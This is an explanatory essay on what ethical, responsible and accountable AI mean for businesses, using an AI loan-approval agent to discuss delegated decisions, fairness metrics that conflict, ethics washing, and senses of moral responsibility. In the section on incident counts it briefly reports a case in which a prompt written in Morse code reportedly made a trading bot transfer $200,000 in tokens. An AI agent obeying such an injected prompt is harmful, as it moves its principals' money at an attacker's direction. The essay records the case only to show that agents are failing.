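# Ethical, Responsible and Accountable AI, and Whether Human Oversight and Control Is a Coherent Goal

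## AI in business and where the three labels came from

Ethical AI, responsible AI and accountable AI are labels for the aim of building and using artificial intelligence in ways that people can defend. Companies use them in policies and job titles, and regulators and scholars use them in guidelines and papers. Many writers treat them as synonyms, though they differ in emphasis. "Ethical" concerns moral values such as fairness and the avoidance of harm, "responsible" concerns the duties that people and firms take on when they build or use a system, and "accountable" concerns who must answer for its effects to someone able to impose consequences. All three also imply a promise, often unstated, that humans will keep oversight and control of the machine.

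### From a score to an action

Most AI in business starts with a model, which is software whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A lender, for example, supplies records of past loans that show each applicant's income and debts and whether they repaid. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model until its estimates closely fit those outcomes. The model can then give a new application a score, such as a 7% chance of default.

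Someone at the lender has to choose a cutoff before using the score to decide who gets a loan. Moving that cutoff from 8% to 5% changes who gets a loan, even though the model stays the same. The cutoff turns the score into a recommendation to approve or decline. If software then carries out the recommendation without an employee's involvement, it becomes an action, such as refusing the applicant.

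An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by planning and taking many actions, with little or no approval of each one. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), similarly defines agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow on their own. Today's agents typically run on a large language model, which developers train on large amounts of text. Engineers give the agent a goal and some tools, such as an email account and access to credit records. The agent uses a tool, chooses its next step based on the result, and repeats this until it reaches the goal or a stopping rule. An agent's mistakes take effect without a person acting on them, unlike those of a system that only advises, and its later steps may depend on them.

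*Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (Moor, 1979) distinguishes a narrow sense of deciding, which is just selecting a course of action, from a broad sense that includes investigating and weighing the options. A coin toss can decide a matter in the narrow sense. The philosopher James Moor argued that a checkers program of the time already decided in the broad sense. A loan agent that notices a missing payslip, requests it and compares it with the bank statements easily meets that definition too.

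Moor's other distinction, between the ability to decide and the power to decide, matters more for business. Power comes from authority that somebody grants. Many people could make a president's decisions, but an election gives only one of them the power to do so. Similarly, a loan agent has power over applicants only because a lender granted it. Moor wrote, "To delegate decision making power is to delegate control."

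### A lender with 10,000 applications a day

Suppose a lender receives 10,000 loan applications a day and lets an AI agent gather the documents, decide each case and notify the applicant. The lender names one team of employees to oversee the agent.

The company that developed the agent and put it on the market is the provider. The lender is the deployer, because it uses the agent under its own authority. It is also the agent's principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. Applicants may correspond only with software, but any loan they get is a contract with the lender. The overseers watch or review the agent's work and are supposed to be able to intervene. The ability to intervene is less than full control. The applicants are the affected persons, who live with the result and have the least say in how the system runs. One firm can hold several of these roles, as a bank does when it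 builds its own agent.

If an employee spent six minutes on each file, one day's applications would take 1,000 hours, or the full working day of 125 people. A team of ten would have less than half a minute per file. So a team of ordinary size must either check a sample or let the agent choose which cases the team sees.

The stakes of these decisions depend on whose losses count. Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making*, an article on IBM's website, reports the consultant Guy Pearce's view that AI lending is a relatively low-stakes use. In the worst case Pearce describes, borrowers default and the company has to take legal action. This leaves out the harm to a family that the agent wrongly turns away. The lender may never notice that mistake, because it cannot see whether the family would have repaid the loan. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field from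 Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, covers the applicants' side in its example of fairness, in which a bank compares approval and error rates across demographic groups before using a credit model.

The same report describes the ownership of AI systems as ill-specified, which leaves it unclear whether the companies that develop them or the customers that buy them should answer for the results. In the loan case, the lender can blame the provider's agent for misreading payslips, and the provider can reply that the lender chose the cutoff and the size of the team.

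### How common such systems are

Large firms are taking up AI agents quickly. Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among those at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% reported using agents beyond the pilot stage in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%.

These figures describe the survey's respondents, more than a third of whom work at billion-dollar organisations, and are well above those for business as a whole. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which draws on a nationally representative survey, put the share of American businesses using any kind of AI at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and early May 2026. A working paper from the same bureau, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), reports that 66%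 of firms using AI use it only to augment tasks. A lender that hands whole decisions to an agent is therefore ahead of most businesses, though AI is common in its sector. Among very large firms in finance, information and professional services, 50% to 60% use AI.

Recorded harms are rising too. The usual source for the count is the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms and near harms from AI in use. According to Stanford HAI, it recorded 362 incidents in 2025 and 233 in 2024, while the yearly number stayed under 100 until 2022. The trend is hard to interpret because more use and more press attention would raise the count even if each system were as safe as before. Human editors vet the submissions, and coverage leans towards English-language media and conspicuous cases. In survey data that Stanford HAI also presents, the share of organisations reporting an AI incident stayed at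 8% from 2024 to 2025, although those affected tended to report more incidents each in 2025.

The database's own staff warn against reading too much into its clusters. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) counted 148 new records from May to July 2026, including a cluster from Kosovo that arose largely because Atherton had searched for cases there. Eleven of the 148 fall under agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. In one, somebody reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. These records show that agents with access to money and accounts are already failing outside the laboratory, but eleven are too few to estimate how often.

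### Where the words came from

Unease about handing decisions to computers is older than any of the three labels. One early critic was Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (ben-Aaron, 1985), an interview in MIT's student newspaper, credits him with designing the first computerized banking system. In 1966 he released ELIZA, a program that played a psychotherapist, and he was troubled that users believed it was intelligent. He published a book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, in 1976. According to Just Tech's short guide of the same name, the book's main distinction is between deciding, which is computation and can therefore be programmed, and choosing, which requires judgment.

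Weizenbaum conceded that a computer might reach correct verdicts in a courtroom or a psychiatric clinic, but he objected to the basis on which it would reach them. He concluded, as quoted in Berry's *Judging Computation* (2024), that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom." Moor replied that Weizenbaum had confused a lack of information with a lack of competence. He argued that an informed outsider can decide well, and that we can check this by examining the record of decisions and the reasons offered for them. On Moor's approach, the lender could justify using its agent if it had good enough evidence. Weizenbaum's approach allows that some decisions should not be handed to a computer however accurate it is, though whether lending is one of them is open to dispute.

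The later terms came into use piecemeal. *What is Accountable AI?*, an essay by a teacher of business responsibility at the Wharton School, outlines the history. In the 1990s Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum urged the builders of algorithmic decision systems to consider what could go wrong. In the 2010s AI based on deep learning spread through business, scandals hit the large digital platforms, and researchers such as Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published troubling examples of what the systems did. A field formed around these problems before it had a name. Its two leading academic conferences used lists of topics instead of a single name, with one covering fairness, accountability and transparency (FAccT) and the other AI, ethics and society (AIES). The European Union chose "trustworthy AI" when it began work on regulation in 2018. Among practitioners, people working on existing problems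 used "responsible AI" or "AI governance", while those who feared what later systems might do used "AI safety".

For *What is the Difference Between AI Ethics, Responsible AI, and Trustworthy AI?*, Lynch (2022) interviewed two specialists at Northeastern University, Ricardo Baeza-Yates and Cansu Canca. Both preferred "responsible", partly because the law already extends responsibility to institutions, though they admitted that this label is also imperfect. Baeza-Yates thought "trustworthy" misleading for a technology that does not always work, and said that a ticket sold as "trustworthy aviation" a century ago would have been worrying. Canca objected that "ethical AI" suggests a machine with moral intentions. The Wharton essay instead favours "accountable", on the ground that principles have no force without accountability.

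Many companies have taken up "responsible AI". Stanford HAI reports that the share of surveyed businesses with no responsible AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in a year. Practice lags behind policy. The average organisation scored 2.3 on a four-point maturity scale in 2025, where 2 means the firm is still working the practices into its operations.

The terms are hard to compare because writers treat some as parts of others and disagree about which contains which. Canca and Baeza-Yates regard AI ethics as part of responsible AI. Stanford HAI lists accountability among the dimensions of responsible AI, along with fairness and privacy. The Wharton essay makes accountability the central concept and includes moral values and legal obligations within it. When a lender announces a commitment to responsible AI, applicants therefore learn little until it explains which duties it means.

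### "A computer can never be held accountable"

The origin of the most quoted statement in this debate, "A computer can never be held accountable, therefore a computer must never make a ...", is poorly documented. It appears on a page that people attribute to a 1979 IBM training manual. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, an image of the page seems to have first appeared online in a tweet of February 2017. The page had reportedly turned up among a father's work papers, and the person who posted the image later wrote that a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's corporate archivist searched the collection several times without finding it, but this is weak evidence against the attribution because branch offices commonly produced material that nobody archived.

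IBM's website now quotes the sentence at the top of Bonderud's article, crediting it only to "IBM Training Manual, 1979", so the company's use of it does not independently confirm the source. The only evidence is an image and the word of the person who posted it. The page may well be genuine, but nothing shows that it ever stated IBM policy.

Moor's article, which is securely documented, dates from the same year and starts from nearly the same premise. "One cannot sue a computer," Moor wrote, and he held that computers bear no legal or moral responsibility for their decisions. The IBM page's step from "cannot be held accountable" to "must never decide" depends on a further assumption, that whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. Moor did not share that assumption. He thought people could delegate a decision and remain responsible for delegating it, so they must keep asking how competent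 the computer is, how its competence has been demonstrated, and why a computer rather than a person should decide in this situation. He expected economic incentives to discourage people from asking these questions.

Moor reserved only decisions about basic goals, values and the priorities among them entirely for humans. He rejected the rule that people must always be able to override a computer. If computers drove cars with far fewer deaths than human drivers, and accidents rose sharply whenever people took over, he saw a persuasive case for removing the override.

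Under the IBM page's reasoning, the lender could not use its agent at all if approving loans counts as a management decision. Moor would allow the agent, provided that the lender sets the agent's goals itself and can show that the agent is competent. Businesses that deploy such agents have in effect accepted Moor's position, whether or not they have asked his questions.

Yet public discussion of responsible AI still emphasizes control. In the opinion article *Who's in control of your business?*, Vincze (2026), who heads a firm that sells AI governance services, tells executives who cannot prove they are in control that "you have no business claiming that your AI is responsible." To apply that standard, the lender needs to know what "ethical", "responsible" and "accountable" each require of it, and whether it could satisfy one while failing another. It also needs to know whether the control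 these labels seem to imply makes sense, given that it bought the agent so that its employees would no longer have to decide 10,000 applications a day.

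## What ethical AI means

A lender that calls its AI loan agent "ethical" could mean that the agent acts for moral reasons, as a conscientious loan officer might. It could also mean that the agent's decisions meet moral standards, however the software reaches them. Or it could mean that the people who developed and deployed the agent acted rightly, for instance by obtaining the training records lawfully and testing the agent before release.

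One of these claims can be true while another is false. An agent could treat every applicant fairly even though its provider trained it on records without permission. A careful provider and a careful lender could also miss a flaw that makes the agent turn away good applicants. Lynch describes autonomous systems as "only as ethical as the intent of the people who create them", which overlooks honest mistakes.

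Writers often move from claims about an AI's own values to claims about what organisations should do. *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations* (Hogenhout, 2021) starts from the idea that developers must give complex AI general morals and values of its own, but its recommendations are mostly for the organisation: a set of principles, assessment methods, a policy and staff training.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

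Moor sorted machines into four kinds in 2006. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) restated the distinction and applied it to software as well as robots.

An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. Moor's example is a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent, such as a cash machine that checks the balance and limits daily withdrawals, has ethical considerations built into its design. An explicit ethical agent can identify ethically relevant information in varied situations, apply general principles to it and resolve conflicts between those principles. A full ethical agent can do the same and has consciousness, intentions and free will, as a normal adult does.

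Every loan agent has an ethical impact, including one that discriminates, so a firm that advertises "ethical AI" must mean more than that. It cannot credibly mean a full ethical agent, since nobody has shown that a commercial product has the features Moor lists. That leaves implicit and explicit ethical agents. The lender makes its agent an implicit ethical agent if it blocks the agent's access to applicants' religion or caps loans relative to income. The agent is closer to an explicit one if the lender instructs it to be considerate to people in temporary hardship and never to lend more than an applicant can repay, and relies on it to decide what to do when both instructions apply.

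In 2007, Moor regarded explicit ethical agents as futuristic. Many developers now give language models general principles in ordinary prose. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examined 40,079 files that configure coding agents, which are AI agents that write software, and found at least one ethics-related statement in 39.4% of them. Some of these files contain text that the model interprets, which resembles Moor's explicit kind. Others set up hooks, which are commands that run automatically at fixed points and resemble his implicit kind. Moor allowed that the difference between the two kinds may be one of degree. The files show what developers ask of their agents, but not whether the agents comply.

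Moor again proposed finding out by looking at a machine's decisions and its reasons for them, and he expected the reasons to be the better evidence. But a language model can write a fluent defence of either approving or refusing the same loan, so a lender would now learn more from the model's decisions than from its reasons.

Competence does not give a machine the authority to decide. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor imagines a robot that could competently choose a person's next meal, although that person might justifiably prefer to choose it themselves. A business can sensibly use "ethical AI" to claim either that a system's behaviour meets moral standards or that the people responsible for it acted rightly, but in both cases it has to say which standards it means.

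### Principle lists

Companies and governments have mostly defined ethical AI through lists of principles. The best-known review of these lists, by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), covers 84 documents, about a fifth of them from private companies and another fifth from government agencies. The researchers found the documents through web pages that collect links to guidelines, Google searches and citations, and kept adding new ones until April 2019. They then labelled the relevant passages by topic and grouped the labels into eleven principles.

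Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 documents, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm in 60, responsibility in 60 and privacy in 47. The other six principles were doing good (41), freedom and autonomy (34), trust (28), sustainability (14), dignity (13) and solidarity (6).

These counts overstate the agreement, because each principle groups several related terms. "Justice and fairness" included bias, diversity, access and the right to challenge a decision, while "responsibility" included accountability and liability. Two documents could therefore be counted as agreeing even if they recommended different things. Jobin and colleagues found that the documents differed on what the principles mean, why they matter, whom they apply to and how to carry them out. Some remedies also conflicted. Collecting larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, for example, but is hard to combine with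 giving individuals more control over their data.

Later, larger reviews have reached similar results. *Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) analysed 200 documents from 37 countries and identified 17 principles. The leading ones were much the same, with reliability and safety now among the top five. Definitions still varied. One guideline defined fairness as AI providing social and economic opportunities for everyone, and another as AI systems not causing unjust harm. A lender could satisfy the second definition by treating its existing applicants properly, while the first might require it to seek out people who had never had credit. Only 2% of the documents offered practical tools, and 98% contained guidance with no legal force.

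Corrêa and colleagues also summarise a smaller review by Fjeld and colleagues. Of the 36 documents in that review, 69% included a call for human control of technology, and all 36 included fairness.

Almost two thirds of the 200 documents date from 2017 to 2019, but the gap between principle and practice has outlasted that period. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still describes guidelines that converged on principles but not on how to apply them. Part of the difficulty comes from the technology. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue in *AI and Ethics* that nobody can specify every goal, side effect and ethical constraint in advance, because AI systems work out for themselves how to reach a goal.

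### Two kinds of fairness that conflict

Better definitions would not remove every difficulty, because two reasonable principles can conflict. Many people would accept that a fair lender should approve the same share of applicants in each social group and make mistakes at the same rate in each group, but a lender generally cannot do both.

Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for a loan. In group A, 80 would repay it, and in group B, 50 would. In both groups, the agent approves 90% of the people who would repay and 20% of those who would default.

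| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 80 | 50 |
| Would repay, and get a loan | 72 | 45 |
| Would default, and get a loan | 4 | 10 |
| Approval rate | 76% | 55% |

The error rates are equal, but the approval rates are 21 points apart. To bring group B up to 76%, the lender would have to approve 21 more people. Only five of those it refused would repay, so at least 16 of the new loans would go to people who would default. The agent would then approve at least 52% of the likely defaulters in group B, compared with 20% in group A. The lender could instead bring group A down to 55%, but then at least 17 more people who would have repaid would be refused, and the share of good applicants refused in group A would rise from 10% to at least 31%.

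Other numbers would give the same conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group that would repay, *T* the share of repayers whom the agent approves and *F* the share of defaulters whom it approves. The group's approval rate is *pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*. If *T* and *F* are the same in both groups, the gap between the approval rates is

(*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>) × (*T* − *F*),

which here is 0.3 × 0.7, or 21 points. It disappears only if the groups repay at the same rate or if *T* equals *F*, which means that the agent approves defaulters as readily as repayers. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, prove this result and illustrate it with an invented mortgage lender. One version of their model satisfies both principles by selecting 30% of everyone, no better than a lottery, and it rejects 70% of the people who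 would have repaid.

By the same formula, the conflict is minor when the two groups repay at similar rates. If 80% of one group and 78% of the other would repay, the same agent produces a gap of only 1.4 points, which few people would call unfair. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a convention from American employment law, now common in fairness research, that treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's as evidence of adverse impact. With the 21-point gap, group B's rate is 72% of group A's, so an agent with equal error rates would fail that test.

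Which principle should give way is a moral question. If people in group B repay less often because employers and banks shut them out in the past, a lender that insists on equal error rates carries that disadvantage forward. But a loan that somebody cannot repay does not help the borrower. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal false positive rates, one component of equal error rates, do not measure fairness at all. If that is right, the lender has one fewer constraint, but it must still defend whatever measure it keeps.

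The lender may instead choose the measure that is easier to calculate. It can get approval rates from its own records, but to calculate error rates it must know whether the people it refused would have repaid. Bargh and colleagues note that equal selection rates are popular in practice and in legal frameworks partly because calculating them doesn't require this knowledge. Adjusting the data so that both groups appear to have the same record may still leave a disparity. The 2026 evaluation cites a hiring study by Sariola and colleagues in which this adjustment seemed to achieve parity on the usual measures, but the researchers found a disparity of about 10% when they checked it against audit data.

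### Ethics washing

Critics make the harsher complaint that firms use the "ethical AI" label to advertise values without changing what they do. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines ethics washing as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would demand real concessions. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) identifies published principles, in-house ethicists and ethics councils at large technology companies as ways to do this. A sincere company would take these steps too, so they prove little, and comparing a company's promises with its conduct gives better evidence.

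*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on eight commitments they had made to the American government in 2023. The best company scored 83.3% and the worst 13.3%. Scores were especially low on securing trained models against theft and on reporting by third parties. The spread is evidence against accusing every company of ethics washing, but it also shows that the public can't infer much about what a company will do from the fact that it signed.

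*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of people working on AI in companies and offers evidence closer to the loan case. A few of these studies looked at regulated fields such as finance and found that organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided systematic support or assigned staff with the expertise to do it. Across industry more broadly, studies published since 2023 describe more established testing procedures and dedicated jobs. Most of the research consists of interviews, and only two of the 161 papers report controlled experiments, so it is better evidence of how employees describe their work than of whether customers get fairer treatment.

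A company can fail to act on its ethical principles without being insincere. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) uses "ethics suppression" for cases in which ethical review exists but loses influence under competitive pressure, because reviewers can only advise or have too little time. The study compares Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using public documents and reports, which can illustrate the pattern but hardly establish that competition caused it. It is still useful to distinguish suppression from hypocrisy, because exposure might shame a hypocritical company into acting, while a sincere one may need to give its reviewers the power to delay a launch.

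Defenders of ethical principles can reply that a standard may be sound even though firms abuse it. If the lender advertises fairness but never tests for it, the lender is at fault. Critics who accuse the lender of ethics washing also need some standard of fairness to say that it fell short.

This reply is right about standards specific enough that a system could fail to meet them, but it is less convincing for a bare promise of "fairness". The lender in the example could truthfully advertise equal error rates and leave out the 21-point gap in approvals, while a competitor could advertise equal approval rates and leave out a gap in errors. To prevent this, a lender would have to publish its chosen measure, and its reasons for choosing it, before it had the results.

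Even then, the word "ethical" would not settle who must act when the agent falls short. Jobin and colleagues found that guidelines assigned responsibility to developers, designers, institutions or the industry as a whole, and that some, but not all, called for a right to appeal. Australia's national principles, which Zhu and colleagues use as their model, go further than many. They call for a timely process through which people can challenge a system that significantly affects them, and for those responsible at each phase to be identifiable and accountable. But they do not specify whether a refused applicant should go to the lender or to the agent's provider. Someone in group B could show that the agent breaks a published principle and still not know which firm must correct the decision, or whether either must reply.

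## What responsible AI means

"Responsible AI" moves attention from the standards a system should meet to the people who have to make sure it meets them. "Responsible" has several senses, though, and a firm can be responsible in one sense but not in another. Suppose the lender's agent mistakes a nurse's weekly payslip for a monthly one, concludes that the nurse earns less than a quarter of their real income, and refuses a loan the nurse could have repaid.

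| Sense of "responsible" | In the loan example |
|---|---|
| Causing the outcome | The agent's misreading helped to cause the refusal, and so did the lender's cutoff. |
| Holding a duty that comes with a role | The lender's head of credit had a duty to find out, before release, whether the agent could read weekly payslips. |
| Being the one whose character or judgement the act expresses | If managers knew about the misreadings and decided that a repair would cost too much, the refusal expresses how little these applicants mattered to them. |
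| Owing an explanation (answerability) | The nurse can ask the lender why it trusted the agent with this kind of payslip. |
| Deserving blame | A manager who ignored a warning about payslips deserves blame, while one who had no way of knowing may not. |
| Owing compensation | The lender may have to cover the extra interest on a dearer loan that the nurse took elsewhere, even if no employee deserves blame. |

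Many such lists derive from one by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) adapts Hart's list to AI and works out which senses depend on which. The least demanding sense is causing an outcome, which only requires an actor to be a necessary part of some set of conditions that are together enough to produce it. The misreading and the cutoff both meet this requirement, because a low income estimate leads to a refusal only if the lender has set a cutoff above it.

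Moral responsibility also requires that the person could have chosen otherwise and foreseen the consequences, and blame further requires that they fell short of a duty or of the care people generally owe one another. Naming the head of credit as the owner of payslip testing therefore doesn't settle whether that person is to blame, because the provider may have hidden the fault.

### One kind of moral responsibility, or three

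Philosophers disagree about whether expressing a judgement, owing an explanation and deserving blame are separate. Much of the debate goes back to Gary Watson's 1996 article "Two Faces of Responsibility". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* explains, Watson held that an act is attributable to someone when it reveals what they value. Holding them accountable also means making a demand of them and threatening a penalty, which raises a question of fairness. A cruel act may express a person's values, but a terrible upbringing may make it unfair to blame them fully.

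David Shoemaker added answerability as a third kind of responsibility, arguing in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011) that a complete theory needs all three. According to a review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability their judgement, and accountability their regard for others. One of Shoemaker's examples is a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, though she judges him worthless. Her love reveals her character, but Shoemaker thinks it pointless to ask her to justify it.

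In a reply with the same main title, Angela Smith (2012) argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. In her view, to be morally responsible for something is to be open, in principle, to a demand to justify it. It makes no sense to ask a person to justify their height, but it does make sense to ask the mother for a justification, because she could point to years of shared history as a reason. Smith adds that obsessive-compulsive disorder explains much of what a person does, yet most people would not hold the person responsible for the disorder. This suggests that a condition can reveal something about a person without making them responsible for it.

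The two also disagree about sanctions. Shoemaker compares two husbands. One misses his wife's hints about the present she would like and gives her carnations, her least favourite flowers, every anniversary. The other has several affairs. The first wife is disappointed and the second is furious, and Shoemaker concludes that the husbands bear different kinds of responsibility. Smith replies that both must answer for conduct that reflects their judgement, and that the affairs are just a more serious failing. If the first wife finally loses her temper over the carnations, nothing about her husband has changed, so he cannot have acquired a new kind of responsibility.

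This dispute makes only a limited difference in business. Smith also separates being answerable from being at fault, since an answerable person is open to criticism only if they broke some norm. She allows that legal punishment may have further conditions. On either view, the lender can owe the nurse an explanation before anyone knows whether it did wrong. If the explanation reveals a broken duty, Smith would consider the lender already open to blame, while Shoemaker would still ask whether it showed too little regard for its applicants.

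### Whether the system itself can be responsible

The agent helped cause the refusal, so it is causally responsible for it, and it has tasks. Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot have duties, because no legal system treats AI systems as persons. Their other reason, which is contested, is that AI systems cannot choose to act otherwise.

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that language models cannot be morally responsible, because responsibility requires the ability to make commitments. On Keshet's account, a commitment has to mean something to whoever makes it, and they have to be able to recognise the resulting act as their own. A model's words have meaning only for the people who interpret them. The model produces text piece by piece, computing a probability for every possible next piece and usually drawing one at random from the likelier candidates. Keshet argues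 that this random draw adds variety but not choice. A thermometer that shows the wrong temperature has malfunctioned, but it has not made a mistake in the way a person does. By the same reasoning, an agent that writes "I take responsibility for this refusal" has not taken responsibility for it.

The weak step is the inference that a mechanical system cannot make choices. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, points out that human brains also consist of mindless parts. List proposes to credit a system with free will if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as having goals, beliefs and real alternatives, and as acting because of those goals and beliefs. On this view, software that is fully determined at the level of its circuits can still have alternatives at the level where people describe its aims. A chess computer fails the test because a simple description that doesn't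 mention choice explains its moves equally well. List leaves open whether any current system passes, and adds that passing would not be enough for moral responsibility, which also requires moral understanding. Great apes largely lack that understanding, even though they plausibly have free will in this sense.

Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that language models cannot respond to norms. A rule is an explicit constraint, such as a cap on loans relative to income. A norm, such as "do not assert something without adequate evidence", also covers situations that nobody listed. Sarma thinks that a system governed by norms must treat some acts as forbidden, not just undesirable, and must stop when it is about to commit one. But developers commonly train models on human rankings of their answers, which combines accuracy, politeness and safety into a single score, so a model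 used for lending can trade honesty towards applicants against other qualities.

This is a good reason to distrust a model's promise that it would never mislead an applicant, but it is less convincing as a proof that a model cannot be governed by norms. Developers use the score to adjust the model during training, and a finished model can produce its answers without computing any score. Natural selection also shaped humans by something close to a single measure, reproductive success, and Sarma accepts that humans can be governed by norms.

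A more practical objection is that AI systems give us nothing to punish. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that digital systems are too impermanent, and too entangled with large corporations, for anyone to persuade or deter them. If a court fined the loan agent, the lender would pay, and if it ordered the agent's deletion, the lender could start a copy. But the philosopher Moritz Schlick held in 1930 that asking who is responsible just means asking where reward and punishment will work, and retraining fits that description well because it changes what an agent does. Critics of theories like Schlick's answer that blame is also directed at whoever did the wrong, and retraining an agent leaves the nurse with nobody who owes an apology.

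The best argument that AI systems can themselves bear responsibility starts from a comparison with companies. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) recalls the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in 1987 and killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the law held no individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List would hold the company itself responsible, as well as its staff. He argues that AI systems with enough autonomy are also agents distinct from their makers, much as adults are distinct from their parents. Such a system might do harm even if everyone involved was diligent, which would leave a responsibility gap unless the system itself can bear some responsibility.

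The analogy with companies shows that responsibility need not belong to a human being, but it is a weaker guide to the loan agent. A company has assets to pay from and managers who can hear a complaint and change a procedure. List concedes that people make up a company, whereas they typically only cause an AI system to exist, and this difference removes much of what makes corporate sanctions work. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) objects that a system able to represent moral judgements may still have no control over the things it judges. That objection applies to a chatbot that only comments on a loan, but the lender's agent does carry out the refusal, although it has no means of making amends.

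Even on List's account, people keep the responsibility that comes with operating, authorising or designing a system. In the loan case, that covers the overseers, the lender's board and the provider. List would have regulators permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers make it moral or an agreement transfers the liability. Da Silva (2022) disputes this condition in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*. Under either position, a lender that advertises "responsible AI" today cannot pass its own responsibility to the software.

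### Duties, and a process for meeting them

Academic definitions often mix the two readings. In *Responsible AI*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) define responsible AI as an ecosystem in which machines reason and act according to human values and developers are aware of their effects on society. They collected 17,799 articles on themes they count as part of responsible AI, such as fairness, privacy and safety, but their core group of articles that use the term itself has only 380.

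Businesses usually use "responsible AI" more narrowly, to mean that people and firms take on defined duties of care when they build or use AI, and then carry them out. These correspond to the duties in the table that come with a role, and they must be owed to someone. The Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI, summarised in *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), recommends asking whom an agent is responsible to as well as what it is responsible for.

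Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, whose second version dates from 2022, is a well-known corporate example. It has six principles: accountability, transparency, fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and inclusiveness. According to Zhang and colleagues, Microsoft sets detailed targets for these principles, specifies who must meet each target, and provides step-by-step instructions and milestones. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a public counterpart, the AI Risk Management Framework, in 2023. It is voluntary and divides the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. For the loan agent, the two lead to much the same sequence of steps.

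Before it commits to the agent, the lender begins with an impact assessment, which is most of what NIST means by "map". Its staff write down what the agent is for, whom it could affect and how it could fail. They should include people the agent refuses, who are easy to forget because they never become customers.

It then gives each risk a named owner, which falls under "govern". Porter and colleagues consider a role well assigned if it is clear, it suits the context, the person can perform it, and it does not conflict with their other duties. A sales director whose bonus depends on loan volume should not own the risk of unaffordable loans. A team of ten cannot own the accuracy of 10,000 daily decisions if it can only check them by reading the files. For an agent, part of the owner's work comes before any decision. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues,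 2026) regards setting an agent's purposes and limits in advance as already fulfilling a duty that comes with the role.

Testing, or "measure", comes next, and the lender should set the pass mark before it sees the results. Suppose it runs the agent on 2,000 old applications, of which 200 contain weekly payslips, and the agent misreads 30 of those payslips but makes no other errors. The overall error rate is 1.5%, which may look acceptable, but the rate for people paid weekly is 15%. With the same mix of applicants, the agent would misread 150 payslips a day.

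Someone with the authority to reject the agent must then decide whether to release it. They could reject it, approve it, or approve it on the condition that an employee handles every weekly payslip. NIST places this decision under "manage", along with monitoring the released agent, responding to its failures and being able to switch it off. Monitoring matters because the provider may update the model or the lender may move the cutoff, and either change can make the original assessment out of date.

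### A diligent predator and a careful amateur

A hypothetical lender makes the most money from people who cannot pay off a short-term loan and repeatedly pay fees to renew it. It uses an AI agent to find these people, and it follows every step of the responsible AI process. It records in its impact assessment that many borrowers will fall deeper into debt, and it assigns an owner to each risk. It tests the agent and confirms that it finds these borrowers equally well in every social group. An executive approves the release, and the lender monitors the agent to keep it accurate.

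An honest impact assessment would not by itself have stopped the product, because an assessment only records the harm, and someone still has to decide that it is too great. NIST's framework does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate, so this lender can record the harm and accept it. The lender has a disciplined process, but it has carried out tasks rather than duties of care, because nobody in the firm has a duty to protect the borrowers. By the definition above, its AI is not responsible. But anyone who reaches this conclusion must first judge that the loans are wrong, so "responsible" depends on the moral standards that "ethical" was supposed to supply.

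The paperwork also makes the lender easier to blame. A person is to blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen it, and the lender's files show that it foresaw this one.

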